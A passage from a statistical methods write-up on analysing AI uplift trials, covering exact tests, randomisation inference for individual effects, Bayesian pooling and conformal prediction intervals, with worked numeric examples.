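*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) derives similar bounds for graded outcomes with up to eight levels, both for the probability that a person does better with a treatment and for the probability that they do no worse. The laboratory trial's cloning scale, which runs from 0 to 7, has eight levels.

### Fisher's exact test

Hong and colleagues originally planned to compare success rates with a test that relies on a large-sample approximation. Before unblinding, they replaced it with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded.

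The exact test evaluates the hypothesis that AI made no difference to anyone. If that is true, the nine people who completed the core sequence would have done so in either arm, and chance alone determined how many of them were assigned to the AI arm. Chance would put four or more of them there 76% of the time, which is the test's P-value. For cell culture, 95 people succeeded, 53 of them in the AI arm, and chance would put at least that many there 5.9% of the time. The test relies only on the random assignment and needs no assumption about how participants entered the trial or how their abilities vary.

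Critics have long complained that the hypothesis of no effect on anyone is too implausible to be worth testing. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, showed that many tests of that hypothesis are also valid for a more interesting one, that the treatment helped nobody but may have hindered some people. Hindering people can only lower the AI arm's results, so it cannot make a high count in that arm more likely. A small one-sided P-value is therefore evidence that the model helped at least one person, even if it hindered others.

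### Randomisation inference for the largest effects

Caughey and colleagues extend this reasoning to the number of people helped and the size of their gains. In an invented example, ten people are randomly assigned, five to each arm. The scores are 45, 50, 60, 75 and 90 in the AI arm and 18, 23, 31, 36 and 42 in the control arm.

Comparing each person in the AI arm with each person in the control arm gives 25 pairs, and the AI participant wins (scores higher) in all of them. There are 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five. If the model affected nobody, 19 of the 252 would give the AI arm 20 or more wins (P = 0.075) and 28 would give it 19 or more (P = 0.111). An analyst who accepts a 10% miss rate can therefore reject a hypothesis that leaves the AI arm with at least 20 wins.

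To test whether anybody gained more than 17 points, the analyst supposes that nobody did and subtracts 17 from every score in the AI arm. If the hypothesis is true, the adjusted scores are no higher than those people would have got without the model. The AI arm still has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs, which is enough to reject the hypothesis. The same happens for any number below 18, but above 18 the count falls to 19, which is too few to reject it. The analyst can therefore say with 90% confidence that at least one person gained 18 points or more.

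The analyst can next test the hypothesis that at most one person in the AI arm gained more than 2 points. That person's gain could be any size, so the analyst assumes the worst case, in which that person was the top scorer and would have come last without the model. This person then loses all five of their pairs. After the analyst subtracts 2 points from each of the other four scores, the AI arm still wins the remaining 20 pairs, which is enough to reject this hypothesis too. The analyst can no longer reject it once the subtraction exceeds 3 points, so at least two people gained 3 points or more. If two people could have gained any amount, the AI arm would win at most 15 pairs, which is too few to reject anything.

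The average score is 34 points higher in the AI arm, but the method guarantees only that one person gained at least 18 points and another gained at least 3. The guarantees hold simultaneously with 90% confidence, so the analyst does not need to correct for making several statements. They do not identify which people gained.

A similar calculation is possible for the cell culture results, using the published counts. If AI helped at most one person in the AI arm, setting that success aside leaves 52 successes against 42, and P is about 0.08. If it helped at most two, setting both aside leaves 51 against 42, and P is about 0.11. So, with 90% confidence, AI helped at least two of the 77 people in the AI arm. This calculation treats everyone as randomised together, although the trial randomised the morning and afternoon groups separately.

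### Making the quantile method less cautious

Counting pairs works poorly once the analyst has set the top scorers aside. Caughey and colleagues often got more informative results from a statistic that gives extra weight to high scores. They applied it to 20 shoe workers exposed to benzene and 20 matched people who were not, treating exposure as if it had been assigned at random. They concluded with 90% confidence that exposure would increase one kind of chromosome damage in at least 15 of the 40 people.

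Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, point out that the original method is needlessly pessimistic when used to draw conclusions about everyone in a trial. It allows for everyone with a large effect being in the treated arm, which random assignment makes very unlikely. In a trial with equal arms, it provides no information about effects below the median. Chen and Li instead draw conclusions about each arm separately and then combine them. In an education experiment, the original method showed that at least 88 of 233 people gained, or 38%. The same result also means that at least 54% of the 164 people who received the treatment gained.

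The choice of statistic can greatly change the conclusion. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, reanalysed an experiment on teacher training and found that about half of the trained teachers had benefited. With a single, less suitable statistic, they could have concluded that only a small minority had. Trying several statistics and reporting the best result would invalidate the guarantee, so they combine the statistics in one test that accounts for the use of several.

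Even a perfect statistic could not remove the uncertainty about how the potential outcomes pair up. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, use the best possible lower bound on the effect at quantile β, given the scores in the two arms:

largest value, for u between 0 and β, of [AI score at quantile u − control score at quantile (u + 1 − β)].

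In the invented population with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 without AI and 30, 50, 70 and 90 with it, this bound is +10 for any quantile above the 75th percentile. It is −10 for quantiles above the median and up to the 75th percentile, −30 for the next quarter down and −50 for the lowest quarter. A large enough trial could therefore establish that at least a quarter of people gain 10 points or more, but no trial, however large, could rule out from the scores alone that everyone else loses 10, as happens under the "one large gain" pattern. Subtracting the median control score from the median AI score would not distinguish the two patterns, because it gives +10 under both.

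Du and Li prove that their confidence limits approach this bound as a trial grows. To allow for chance, they calculate the bound from the observed scores at quantile β − g instead of β. For arms of 77 and 76 people and a 10% miss rate, their large-sample formula makes g about 0.17. The lower limit for the median effect is then the bound for roughly the 33rd percentile. Reducing g to 0.05 would take about 920 people per arm.

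All these methods apply only to the people in the trial. Conformal intervals can also apply to people outside it, but Lei and Candès have to assume that participants are independent draws from a population. Chen and Li note that such an assumption is sometimes unrealistic. It is at least questionable for volunteers recruited through advertisements around Boston.

### The hierarchical Bayesian model

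Fisher's test uses one outcome at a time. The Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial combines all five tasks. In simplified form, for person i and task t,

log-odds of success = ease of task t + effect of AI on task t (AI arm only) + skill of person i.

The model treats the five AI effects as draws from a common distribution, and the participants' skills as draws from another. This pooling makes the estimates more precise and lets the analyst make a prediction for a similar task that was not in the trial, which an exact test cannot provide. But the analyst has to assume that the tasks are similar enough, that the distributions have roughly the right shape, and that the model's priors are reasonable.

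The data give little support for assuming that the tasks are alike. Hong and colleagues compared versions of the model by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. The version that pooled the tasks scored −309.0 and the version that treated them separately scored −310.8, where higher is better. This difference is small, so the main reason to pool the tasks is the judgement that AI should help about equally with different kinds of laboratory work.

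An analyst could adapt the model to individual effects by giving each person their own response to AI. The results would show how widely ability varied in each arm. But because nobody worked in both arms, they would not show whether the people who gained most from AI would have done well or badly without it. That answer would come largely from the prior, and enrolling more people would not correct it if it were wrong. Recorded characteristics could help, but only with the part of a person's response that they predict.

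### Which method for which question

| Question | Quantity | Suitable method | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many more of N equally motivated people would succeed? | Average effect | Difference in success rates, with a confidence interval | Random assignment; participants who resemble the people of concern |
| Did the model help anyone at all? | Whether any individual effect is above zero | One-sided Fisher's exact test | Random assignment |
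| How much would the model help with a similar task? | Average effect across tasks | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Similar tasks; suitable distributions and priors |
| How widespread is the help? | Share helped | Bounds from the two success rates, within groups where possible | Random assignment; an allowance for sampling error |
| How large were the biggest gains in the trial? | Quantiles of individual effects | Randomisation inference | Random assignment; a choice of statistic made in advance |
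| Which kinds of people gain most? | Average effects within groups | Comparison of the arms within each group | Characteristics measured before assignment; many people per group |
| How much did the model change this person's result, and did they need it to succeed? | One person's effect | Conformal interval | Random assignment; exchangeable participants; coverage only on average over people |

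## Computing an interval for a participant in the trial

For someone in the AI arm, the trial has recorded Y(1), so only Y(0) is missing. Subtracting each end of an interval for Y(0) from Y(1) gives an interval for the individual effect. If someone scored 70 with AI and would have scored between 14 and 66 without it, the model added between 4 and 56 points. The interval for the effect contains the true effect exactly when the interval for Y(0) contains the true Y(0), so the two have the same coverage. The analyst does not need to assume anything about how Y(1) and Y(0) vary together.

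The interval for Y(0) comes from the control arm. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fix a prediction of Y(0) without looking at the scores of the n controls in the calibration set.
2. Calculate an error score for each of these controls. The simplest is the distance between the person's actual score and the prediction.
3. Find the k-th smallest error score, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
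4. Extend the interval for Y(0) by that error score on either side of the prediction. Subtract both ends from the participant's actual score to get the interval for the effect.

### An example with nineteen controls

In an invented trial, nineteen controls score 14, 19, 22, 25, 27, 30, 32, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 54, 58, 63 and 71 out of 100. Before seeing these scores, the researchers predicted that a person without AI would score 40.

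The error scores, in order, are 0, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 13, 14, 15, 18, 18, 21, 23, 26 and 31. For a 90% interval, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the eighteenth smallest error score is 26. The interval for Y(0) is therefore 40 ± 26, or [14, 66]. Suppose a participant drawn at random from the AI arm scored 70. The interval for the effect runs from 70 − 66 = 4 to 70 − 14 = 56.

A 95% interval uses the nineteenth smallest error score, 31. The interval for Y(0) widens to [9, 71] and the interval for the effect to [−1, 61], so the analyst can no longer rule out that the model made this person perform slightly worse.

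The prediction is the same for everyone in the AI arm, so they all get the same interval for Y(0). Their intervals for the effect differ only because their own scores differ. Someone who scored 30 with AI would have a 90% interval of [−36, 16] for the effect, which is as wide as the interval for the person who scored 70.

### Why the ranking guarantees coverage

Suppose twenty people take part and a lottery gives one of them AI. Each person has a score they would get without the model, and therefore an error score, even if nobody observes it. The lottery does not depend on these error scores, so the winner's is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, and has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the eighteen smallest. When it is, at most seventeen controls have smaller error scores, so the winner's cannot exceed the controls' eighteenth smallest, and the interval contains the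 missing Y(0).

The same argument works for an AI arm of any size. Draw one of its members at random and set the others aside, which leaves that participant and the n controls. Whichever n + 1 people these are, random assignment made each of them equally likely to be the one from the AI arm. Their values of Y(0) are therefore exchangeable. Writing E for the participant's unobserved error score and E₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest among the controls,

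P( E ≤ E₍ₖ₎ ) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The first inequality is an equality if no two error scores are the same, and ties can only raise the probability. The second holds because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and the rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. If there are no ties, the coverage of a 90% interval is exactly 90% with nineteen controls and 19/21, or about 90.5%, with twenty.

The interval [14, 66] contains the scores of eighteen of the nineteen controls, or 95% of them, but its guaranteed coverage is 90%. The guarantee is lower because the participant is a twentieth person, whose error score might be larger than that of any control. An analyst who took the range containing 90% of the controls would sometimes get an interval that was too narrow.

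*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the general result for any exchangeable data. It notes that draws without replacement from a fixed, finite list are exchangeable. Random assignment draws the control arm from the list of participants this way. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) develops the same idea for surveys, where the people and their answers are fixed and only the selection is random.

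For someone in the control arm, the analyst swaps the roles of the arms. The analyst uses the AI arm's error scores to compute an interval for the missing Y(1), then subtracts the person's actual score from both ends to get an interval for the effect.

### What random assignment does and does not guarantee

Random assignment guarantees coverage for a randomly chosen participant, but not for every particular person. For example, if one participant would score 98 without AI, further from 40 than anyone else, the interval misses whenever that person is assigned to the AI arm, because no control has as large an error score. Someone who would score 40 without AI is always covered. At least 90% of the intervals for the AI arm contain the true effect on average across all possible assignments, but the share in any one trial may be lower. The guarantee also does not apply to a participant the analyst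 selects because of a high score.

Lei and Candès make the stronger assumption that participants are drawn independently from a population. Each participant's own Y(0) is then random too, so the guarantee also applies to a person chosen in advance, such as the seventh to enrol. But that assumption is doubtful for volunteers, whereas researchers carry out the random assignment themselves and can document it. The weaker assumption of random assignment is therefore a better basis for statements about the trial's own participants.

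Both versions require that one person's result does not depend on which arm other people are in. That is plausible when participants work alone, as they did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but not if people in the AI arm pass on what they learn. Both versions also require that the controls' recorded scores are their true values of Y(0), and this assumption fails if some of them secretly used a model.

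### Where the prediction comes from

Fitting the prediction to the same nineteen scores would tend to make the interval too narrow. The prediction would usually be closer to those scores than to the missing one, so the controls' error scores would understate how far off it might be for the participant.

If the prediction comes from a pilot study or experts' forecasts, the analyst can use every control for calibration. Otherwise, the analyst can randomly set aside some controls as a training set, fit the prediction to them and calibrate on the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the remaining people are still exchangeable after this split, whatever the scores in the training set. In their simulations, Lei and Candès used 75% of the data for training. The same split of the laboratory trial's 76 controls would leave 19 for calibration.

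A small trial can avoid giving up so many controls by using full conformal prediction, which fits the model to everyone at once. Its steps are:

1. Choose a candidate value for the participant's missing Y(0).
2. Add the participant to the controls, as if that value were their real score.
3. Fit the prediction to all n + 1 people and calculate everyone's error score.
4. Keep the candidate if the participant's error score is no larger than the k-th smallest among the controls.
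5. Repeat for every possible value.

When the analyst tries the true value of Y(0), the participant has had the same influence on the prediction as each control, so the ranking argument applies again. This requires a fitting method that does not depend on the order of people in the data.

In the invented trial, suppose the prediction is the average score of all twenty people. If the candidate is 67, the average is 40.7 and the participant's error score is 26.3. The eighteenth smallest error score among the controls is 26.7, so 67 stays in the interval. If the candidate is 68, the participant's error score is 27.25 and the eighteenth smallest among the controls is 26.75, so 68 is excluded. Testing every whole number gives the interval [13, 67] for Y(0), which is only two points wider than before and requires no prediction made in advance. The interval for the effect on the participant who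 scored 70 is now [3, 57].

The drawback is that the analyst has to refit the model for each candidate and each participant. Wieczorek cites an earlier comparison that found the split and full methods often gave very similar intervals and recommended splitting because it is faster. That advice suits large datasets better than uplift trials. A score out of 100 needs 101 fits per participant, and the laboratory trial's eight-level cloning scale needs only eight.

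### Using participants' characteristics to narrow the interval

A single prediction for everyone produces wide intervals because people differ. If a pre-test shows who is likely to do well without the model, the analyst can use a different range for each kind of person. Lei and Candès do this with conformalised quantile regression. Quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile of the scores of people with given characteristics, rather than their average score as ordinary regression does. For a 90% interval, the analyst might estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles, written q_lo(x) and q_hi(x) for people with characteristics x.

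On their own, these estimates carry no guarantee, because the model may be wrong or the training data too few. The analyst therefore checks them against the calibration set, using the error score

V = max( q_lo(x) − Y, Y − q_hi(x) ).

This is the distance by which a person's score falls outside their estimated range. It is negative for anyone inside the range. If η is the k-th smallest of these error scores, the interval for a participant with characteristics x is

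[ q_lo(x) − η, q_hi(x) + η ].

A positive η widens ranges that were too narrow, and a negative η shrinks ranges that were too wide.

Suppose the nineteen controls in the example had also taken a pre-test. The ten who did badly on it later scored 14, 19, 22, 25, 27, 30, 32, 34, 38 and 42 in the trial, and the nine who did well scored 36, 40, 45, 47, 50, 54, 58, 63 and 71. From a separate training set, the researchers had estimated a range of 15 to 45 for people who did badly on the pre-test and 35 to 65 for people who did well. Only two controls scored outside their range. One scored 14, one point below it, and the other scored 71, six points above it. The eighteenth smallest error score is therefore 1.

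| Pre-test | Estimated range | 90% interval for Y(0) | Effect on someone who scored 70 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 to 45 | [14, 46] | [24, 56] |
| Strong | 35 to 65 | [34, 66] | [4, 36] |

Each interval is 32 points wide, compared with 52 without the pre-test. For a participant who scored 70, the interval now starts at a gain of 24 points if their pre-test was weak and 4 points if it was strong.

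If the model is bad, the intervals become wider, but coverage is still guaranteed to be at least 90%. Suppose the researchers had mixed up the labels, and used 35 to 65 for people with weak pre-tests and 15 to 45 for people with strong ones. The eighteenth smallest error score would be 21, and each interval would be 72 points wide, which is worse than ignoring the pre-test.

The characteristics must be measured before assignment. If being in the AI arm changes someone's survey answers, that person is no longer exchangeable with the controls. The characteristics also have to predict the outcome, but experience in biology hardly did so in the laboratory trial.

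### When some people are more likely to get AI than others

Kivaranovic, Ristl and colleagues (2020) applied conformal prediction to randomised trials independently of Lei and Candès, in *Conformal prediction intervals for the individual treatment effect*. They also calibrated within each arm and proved that coverage holds in samples of any size. Their proof allows the number of controls to be random, as it is when researchers toss a coin for each participant, because the ranking argument works whatever that number turns out to be. But the proof requires every participant to have the same chance of getting AI.

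Some trials divide people into groups, called strata, and use different odds of assignment to the AI arm in each. For example, researchers who can recruit only a few trained technicians might want most of them to use the model. The controls then include too few technicians to represent the AI arm, so a simple ranking of error scores would be misleading.

Lei and Candès correct this with weights, using a method from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). If people with characteristics x have a probability e(x) of getting AI, each control with those characteristics gets the weight

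w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x)).

If three quarters of technicians get AI, w = 0.75/0.25 = 3, so each technician in the control arm represents three in the AI arm. When everyone has a one-in-two chance of getting AI, as in the laboratory trial, all the weights are 1 and the analyst can ignore them. The interval for a control's missing Y(1) uses the inverse weights, (1 − e(x))/e(x).

The analyst then adds up the controls' weights in order of increasing error score and finds the first score at which the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the participant's own weight, which the analyst assigns to an infinitely large error score. Including this weight serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the formula for k.

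Suppose the prediction is 40, as in the original example, and the four controls who scored 54, 58, 63 and 71 are technicians with a 75% chance of AI, while the other fifteen are students with a 50% chance. The controls' weights add up to 15 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 27. A student in the AI arm brings the total to 28, and 90% of that is 25.2. The controls with error scores of 26 or less have a combined weight of only 24, so the analyst uses the next error score, 31. The 90% interval for Y(0) is [9, 71], compared with [14, 66] before weighting. A technician in the AI arm brings the total to 30, and the interval is the same.

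The proof behind these weights assumes that each person's assignment is independent of everyone else's. Many trials fix how many people from each stratum go into each arm, so one student's place in the AI arm leaves fewer places for the others. Wieczorek notes that the proof doesn't apply to stratified samples of this kind, and recommends calculating a separate interval within each stratum. This restores the guarantee, both overall and within each stratum, but leaves fewer controls for each interval. In the example, the fifteen students give an interval of [14, 66], but four technicians are too few for any finite 90% interval.

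Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, show how to keep all the strata together when their sizes are fixed. If a stratum makes up a share q of the people for whom the analyst wants intervals and contains m of the controls in the calibration set, each of those controls gets the weight q/m. There is no extra weight at infinity. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − (the largest value of q/m in any stratum).

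The proof only requires people to be exchangeable within each stratum, which separate randomisation provides. The possible loss of coverage depends on the smallest strata. If a trial had 76 controls in the calibration set and two equal session groups in each arm, q/m would be 0.5/38, and a 90% interval would have at least 88.7% coverage. In the example with four technicians among the controls, if the AI arm has twelve technicians and fifteen students, q/m is (12/27)/4 = 0.11 for technicians, and the guaranteed coverage falls to about 79%.

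These are worst cases, but Bhattacharyya and Barber construct an example in which the loss is nearly that large. In one of their simulations, a single stratum with only one person reduced coverage about as much as having one person in every stratum. They designed that simulation to be as difficult as possible, and they expect average stratum size to matter more in typical data.

### How the intervals performed in simulations

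The guarantee sets a minimum for coverage but does not show how wide the intervals will be or how other methods compare. Lei and Candès tested both with simulated data, in which they knew every individual effect. They set Y(0) to zero for everyone, so the individual effect was Y(1), and made the average effect depend smoothly on two characteristics. Each dataset had 1,000 people, each with a 25% to 50% chance of treatment.

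Each of the eight scenarios had 10 or 100 recorded characteristics, which were either independent or strongly correlated, and individual variation that was either the same for everyone or larger for some people than for others. Lei and Candès generated 100 datasets for each scenario and checked 95% intervals on 10,000 new people per dataset.

Conformalised quantile regression was compared with three established methods: causal forest, X-learner and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). Causal forest and X-learner are machine-learning methods that estimate the average effect among people with given characteristics. BART adds together many small decision trees and can produce prediction intervals for individuals.

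| Method | Coverage of individual effects when variation was equal | Coverage when variation differed between people |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | Far below 95% | Far below 95% |
| X-learner | Far below 95% | Far below 95% |
| BART prediction intervals | On target | Too low, especially with correlated characteristics |
| Conformalised quantile regression | Close to 95% | Close to 95% |

Causal forest and X-learner failed because their intervals are meant for averages. Lei and Candès included them to show the danger of applying such intervals to individuals. But both methods also covered the averages too rarely, and did worse with 100 characteristics than with 10. Their theoretical guarantees apply only as samples become very large, and 1,000 people were evidently not enough.

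BART failed instead because its standard version assumes that individual variation is equally large for everyone, which made its intervals too narrow for the people whose results varied most. When Lei and Candès used BART to estimate the percentiles and then calibrated the intervals, coverage returned to about 95%. But their widths varied a great deal from one dataset to the next, because the calibration had to make up for poor estimates.

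Where BART's assumption was correct, the narrowest possible intervals, based on perfect knowledge of the percentiles, would have averaged 3.92 units wide. The calibrated BART intervals were almost as narrow, although only about 417 of the 1,000 people had received the treatment and could contribute to them. Uplift trials have far fewer participants, which may favour simpler models. Kivaranovic and colleagues ran simulations with 300 to 2,000 people and concluded that, in small samples, a simple model can give narrower intervals than a complex one even when the simple model is wrong.

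Lei and Candès also sorted the simulated people into ten groups by how much their results varied, and checked coverage in each group. When the percentiles were estimated by random forests or gradient boosting, two other methods based on decision trees, the conformal intervals had roughly the right coverage across the groups. With BART, their coverage was less accurate, though still better than that of BART alone.

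In *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) found a much bigger gap. In their simulations, a conformal method that calibrated on everyone covered 94.5% of individual effects when the target was 90%, but only 62.3% in the worst-covered band of people with similar characteristics. They propose giving more weight to calibration data from people who resemble the participant. In tests with 20 characteristics, this covered 98% of effects in the worst band, compared with 58% to 87% for methods that calibrated on everyone. The average width was similar, but 4.7% of the intervals were infinitely wide. Infinite intervals would probably be more common in an uplift trial, because a calibration set of a few dozen controls contains few people who closely resemble any one participant.

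## Predicting uplift for someone outside the trial

Policymakers mostly care about people who were never in the trial. For such a person both Y(1) and Y(0) are missing, so the analyst has no observed score to subtract from and must predict the effect from the person's characteristics alone. Random assignment is no longer enough to guarantee coverage, because randomisation determined which arm the participants joined but not who took part. The new person must also be drawn from the same population as the participants. Lei and Candès consider this problem far more ambitious than the previous one and offer three procedures.

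### Subtracting one interval from another

The simplest procedure uses the AI arm to compute an interval for Y(1) and the control arm to compute one for Y(0), each with a miss rate of α/2. If these are [L₁, R₁] and [L₀, R₀], the interval for the effect is

[ L₁ − R₀, R₁ − L₀ ].

The effect can fall outside this range only if at least one of the two intervals fails to contain its outcome. The probability of that is at most α/2 + α/2 = α, regardless of how Y(1) and Y(0) depend on each other. Lei and Candès call this the naive approach.

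In the invented trial with nineteen controls, the 95% interval for Y(0) was [9, 71]. Suppose nineteen people in the AI arm give a 95% interval of [22, 88] for Y(1). The 90% interval for a newcomer's effect then runs from 22 − 71 = −49 to 88 − 9 = 79. It is 128 points wide, whereas the 90% interval for a participant in the AI arm was 52 points wide. The newcomer's interval is wider because its width is the sum of two widths, 62 and 66, each from a 95% interval rather than a 90% one.

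### The nested method, without and with a guarantee

The nested method starts from the narrower intervals that participants get:

1. Split the participants at random into two groups.
2. Use the first group to calibrate intervals for a missing outcome, with a miss rate of α.
3. Give each person in the second group an interval for their own effect. Only one of their outcomes is missing, so there is no need to halve α.
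4. Fit a model that predicts the two ends of these intervals from people's characteristics, and apply it to the newcomer.

For the last step, Lei and Candès suggest estimating, for example, the 40th percentile of the lower ends and the 60th percentile of the upper ends. They call this version inexact because it doesn't control the error of the final fit.

The exact version adds a second round of conformal calibration, with the intervals themselves as the outcomes. The analyst divides the second group again and uses one part to fit predicted ends m_L(x) and m_R(x). Each person in the other part, whose interval is [C_L, C_R], gets the error score

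V = max( m_L(x) − C_L, C_R − m_R(x) ).

Each person's score is how far their interval extends beyond the predicted one. The analyst finds the cut-off for a miss rate of γ in the usual way and extends both ends of the predicted interval by that amount. The extended interval has at least a 1 − γ chance of containing the whole interval that the newcomer would have received as a participant. That interval misses the effect with probability at most α, so the overall miss rate is at most α + γ. For 90% coverage, the analyst could set α and γ to 0.05 each. Splitting the sample this many times quickly reduces the number of participants available for each step.

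### What a guarantee costs in width

Lei and Candès compared the three procedures on a synthetic dataset that the organisers of a 2018 workshop had generated from the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large randomised trial of a behavioural intervention. They simulated both outcomes for students with realistic characteristics. In each of 100 runs, they computed 95% intervals from 1,000 simulated students and checked them on 5,000 others. The intervals from subtraction and the exact nested method covered more than 95% of the effects. The inexact method reached the 95% target with much shorter intervals.

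*Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects* (Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan, 2023) reports figures for a similar test with a 90% target and a different machine-learning method. The test also used IHDP, a benchmark that combines real characteristics with simulated outcomes.

| Procedure | Learning-mindset data: coverage | Average width | IHDP: coverage | Average width |
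|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 100% | 4.18 | 98% | 8.88 |
| Nested, exact | 100% | 4.27 | 100% | 10.0 |
| Nested, inexact | 93% | 2.09 | 86% | 5.08 |

Intervals with a coverage guarantee were roughly twice as wide as those without one. The exact nested method's intervals were no narrower than subtraction's in either test, so subtraction looks like the better choice for a small trial that needs a guarantee. It is also simpler and uses each arm's data more fully. The inexact method has no guarantee, and its coverage fell short of 90% on IHDP.

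Alaa and colleagues propose a more direct approach, calibrating on a noisy stand-in for each participant's effect that equals the true effect on average. The best version that reached its target was narrower than subtraction on IHDP (7.98) but wider on the learning-mindset data (5.21). Its theoretical guarantee holds only for miss rates below a data-dependent threshold, which may be lower than 0.1.

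Lei and Candès also applied the inexact method to the workshop's dataset. They split the students in half, used each half to compute intervals for the other, and repeated this for 100 splits. Some intervals lay entirely above zero, but only at miss rates above 25%. None lay entirely below zero, even at 50%. *Extended Fiducial Inference for Individual Treatment Effects via Deep Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the exercise with a method based on neural networks and found fewer students with clear effects than the conformal method had.

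The dataset covers 10,391 students from 76 schools, nearly 70 times as many people as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which had 153. If the narrowest of the three methods could identify hardly anyone in this dataset at conventional coverage, it is unlikely to identify people outside the smaller trial unless AI's effect is very large compared with the differences between people.

### Why nobody can identify the narrowest interval

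Even a very large trial would not show how wide the interval needs to be, because the scores in the two arms do not show how Y(1) and Y(0) pair up. Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, describe this pairing with the correlation ρ between Y(1) and Y(0) among people with the same characteristics. The lower ρ is, the more the effects vary from person to person. In the invented four-person example, ρ is 1 under "even gains" and −0.2 under "one large gain".

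When scores follow a bell curve and the trial is large enough to remove all estimation error, the narrowest 90% interval extends

√( a² + b² − 2ρab )

either side of the average effect, where a and b are the half-widths of the 90% intervals for Y(1) and Y(0). The table below, calculated here, applies this to an ideal trial in which scores in both arms have a standard deviation of 1 and no recorded characteristic predicts them. With a 90% target, subtraction gives an interval 7.84 wide whatever the value of ρ. So does the exact nested method with α = γ = 0.05. The inexact method, with the 40th and 60th percentiles, gives 3.80.

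| Correlation ρ | Narrowest 90% interval | Coverage by subtraction | Coverage by the inexact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.29 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 0 | 4.65 | 99.4% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 5.70 | 98% | 73% |
| −1 | 6.58 | 95% | 66% |

Subtraction reaches the target coverage in every row, but its intervals are wider than necessary in most of them. The inexact method is adequate only if ρ is high enough, which no trial can check. It still reached its target in the test by Lei and Candès, where the random parts of Y(1) and Y(0) were independent, probably because intervals fitted to 1,000 people tend to be wider than ideal ones. Bodik and colleagues simulated a range of correlations with 2,000 people per dataset. The inexact method and two newer methods covered far too few effects when ρ was −0.5 or lower, and the inexact method covered too many when ρ was 0.5 or higher.

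Bodik and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for ρ and reporting an interval for several values within it. They argue that ρ is usually positive, because stable traits affect a person's results under either treatment. Their evidence includes 30 crossover studies, in which each person receives both treatments at different times. The correlation exceeded 0.5 in 25 of them, and the lowest was about 0.17. But these studies come from a collection used to test whether drug formulations are equivalent, so one would expect people to respond similarly to both formulations. Working with an AI model differs from working without one much more than two such formulations differ from each other.

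There is some reason to expect a positive correlation in uplift trials too. In the laboratory trial, people with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture in both arms, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the control arm and 1.84 in the AI arm, though the second was not statistically significant. But a model that substitutes for skill would help weak participants most, which would lower the correlation. An analyst who assumes that the correlation ρ is at least 0.5 gets a much shorter interval, but its coverage then depends on that assumption, which the trial cannot test.

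Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, avoid the problem by predicting each potential outcome separately, which they consider more useful for many decisions. In an uplift trial, an interval for Y(1) alone would indicate whether a newcomer could reach a dangerous score with the model, without requiring a value for ρ or a halved miss rate. But it would not show whether the person needed the model to reach that score.

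### Weighting the volunteers to resemble another group

The procedures so far assume that someone outside the trial resembles the volunteers, but the people of concern may be older, better educated or more experienced. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) cites evidence that unrepresentative enrolment can cause more bias than flaws within a trial.

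Lei and Candès deal with this through the same weighting that corrects for unequal odds of assignment. When everyone in the trial had the same chance of getting AI, the weight for a participant with characteristics x is

w(x) = (share of the target group with characteristics x) / (share of the trial's source population with characteristics x).

The method again assigns the newcomer's own weight to an infinite error score. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two conditions for this to work. People with the same characteristics must have the same distribution of results in the source and target populations, and every kind of person in the target population must also occur in the source population.

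Consider a target group in which half the people have at least a bachelor's degree. In the laboratory trial, 7 of the 76 controls reported one. Four others did not report their education, and the following calculation counts them as non-graduates. The weights are

graduate: 0.5 ÷ (7/76) = 5.43

non-graduate: 0.5 ÷ (69/76) = 0.55.

The weights add up to 76, and seven people now account for half of that total. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 76² ÷ 227, or about 25, so the 76 controls provide roughly as much information as 25 equally weighted ones.

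Suppose the newcomer is a graduate. Their own weight raises the total to 81.43, of which the controls make up only 93.3%. A 95% interval for Y(0) would need the controls to make up at least 95%, so it is unbounded and includes every possible score from 0 to 100. A 90% interval is finite, but the controls with errors beyond its cut-off can weigh no more than 2.71 in total. The cut-off must therefore be at least as large as the errors of all seven graduates and all but four of the non-graduates. For a newcomer without a degree, who adds only 0.55 to the total, both intervals are finite.

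These intervals are for Y(0) alone. Obtaining a 90% interval for the effect by subtraction requires a 95% interval from each arm, so the result is unbounded for a graduate. The AI arm had 15 graduates among 77 people, so the analyst could keep the interval finite by allowing a miss rate of 6.7% for Y(0) and 3.3% for Y(1). However, that interval would use the largest error score in each arm and would probably be too wide to be informative.

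### The weights have to be right

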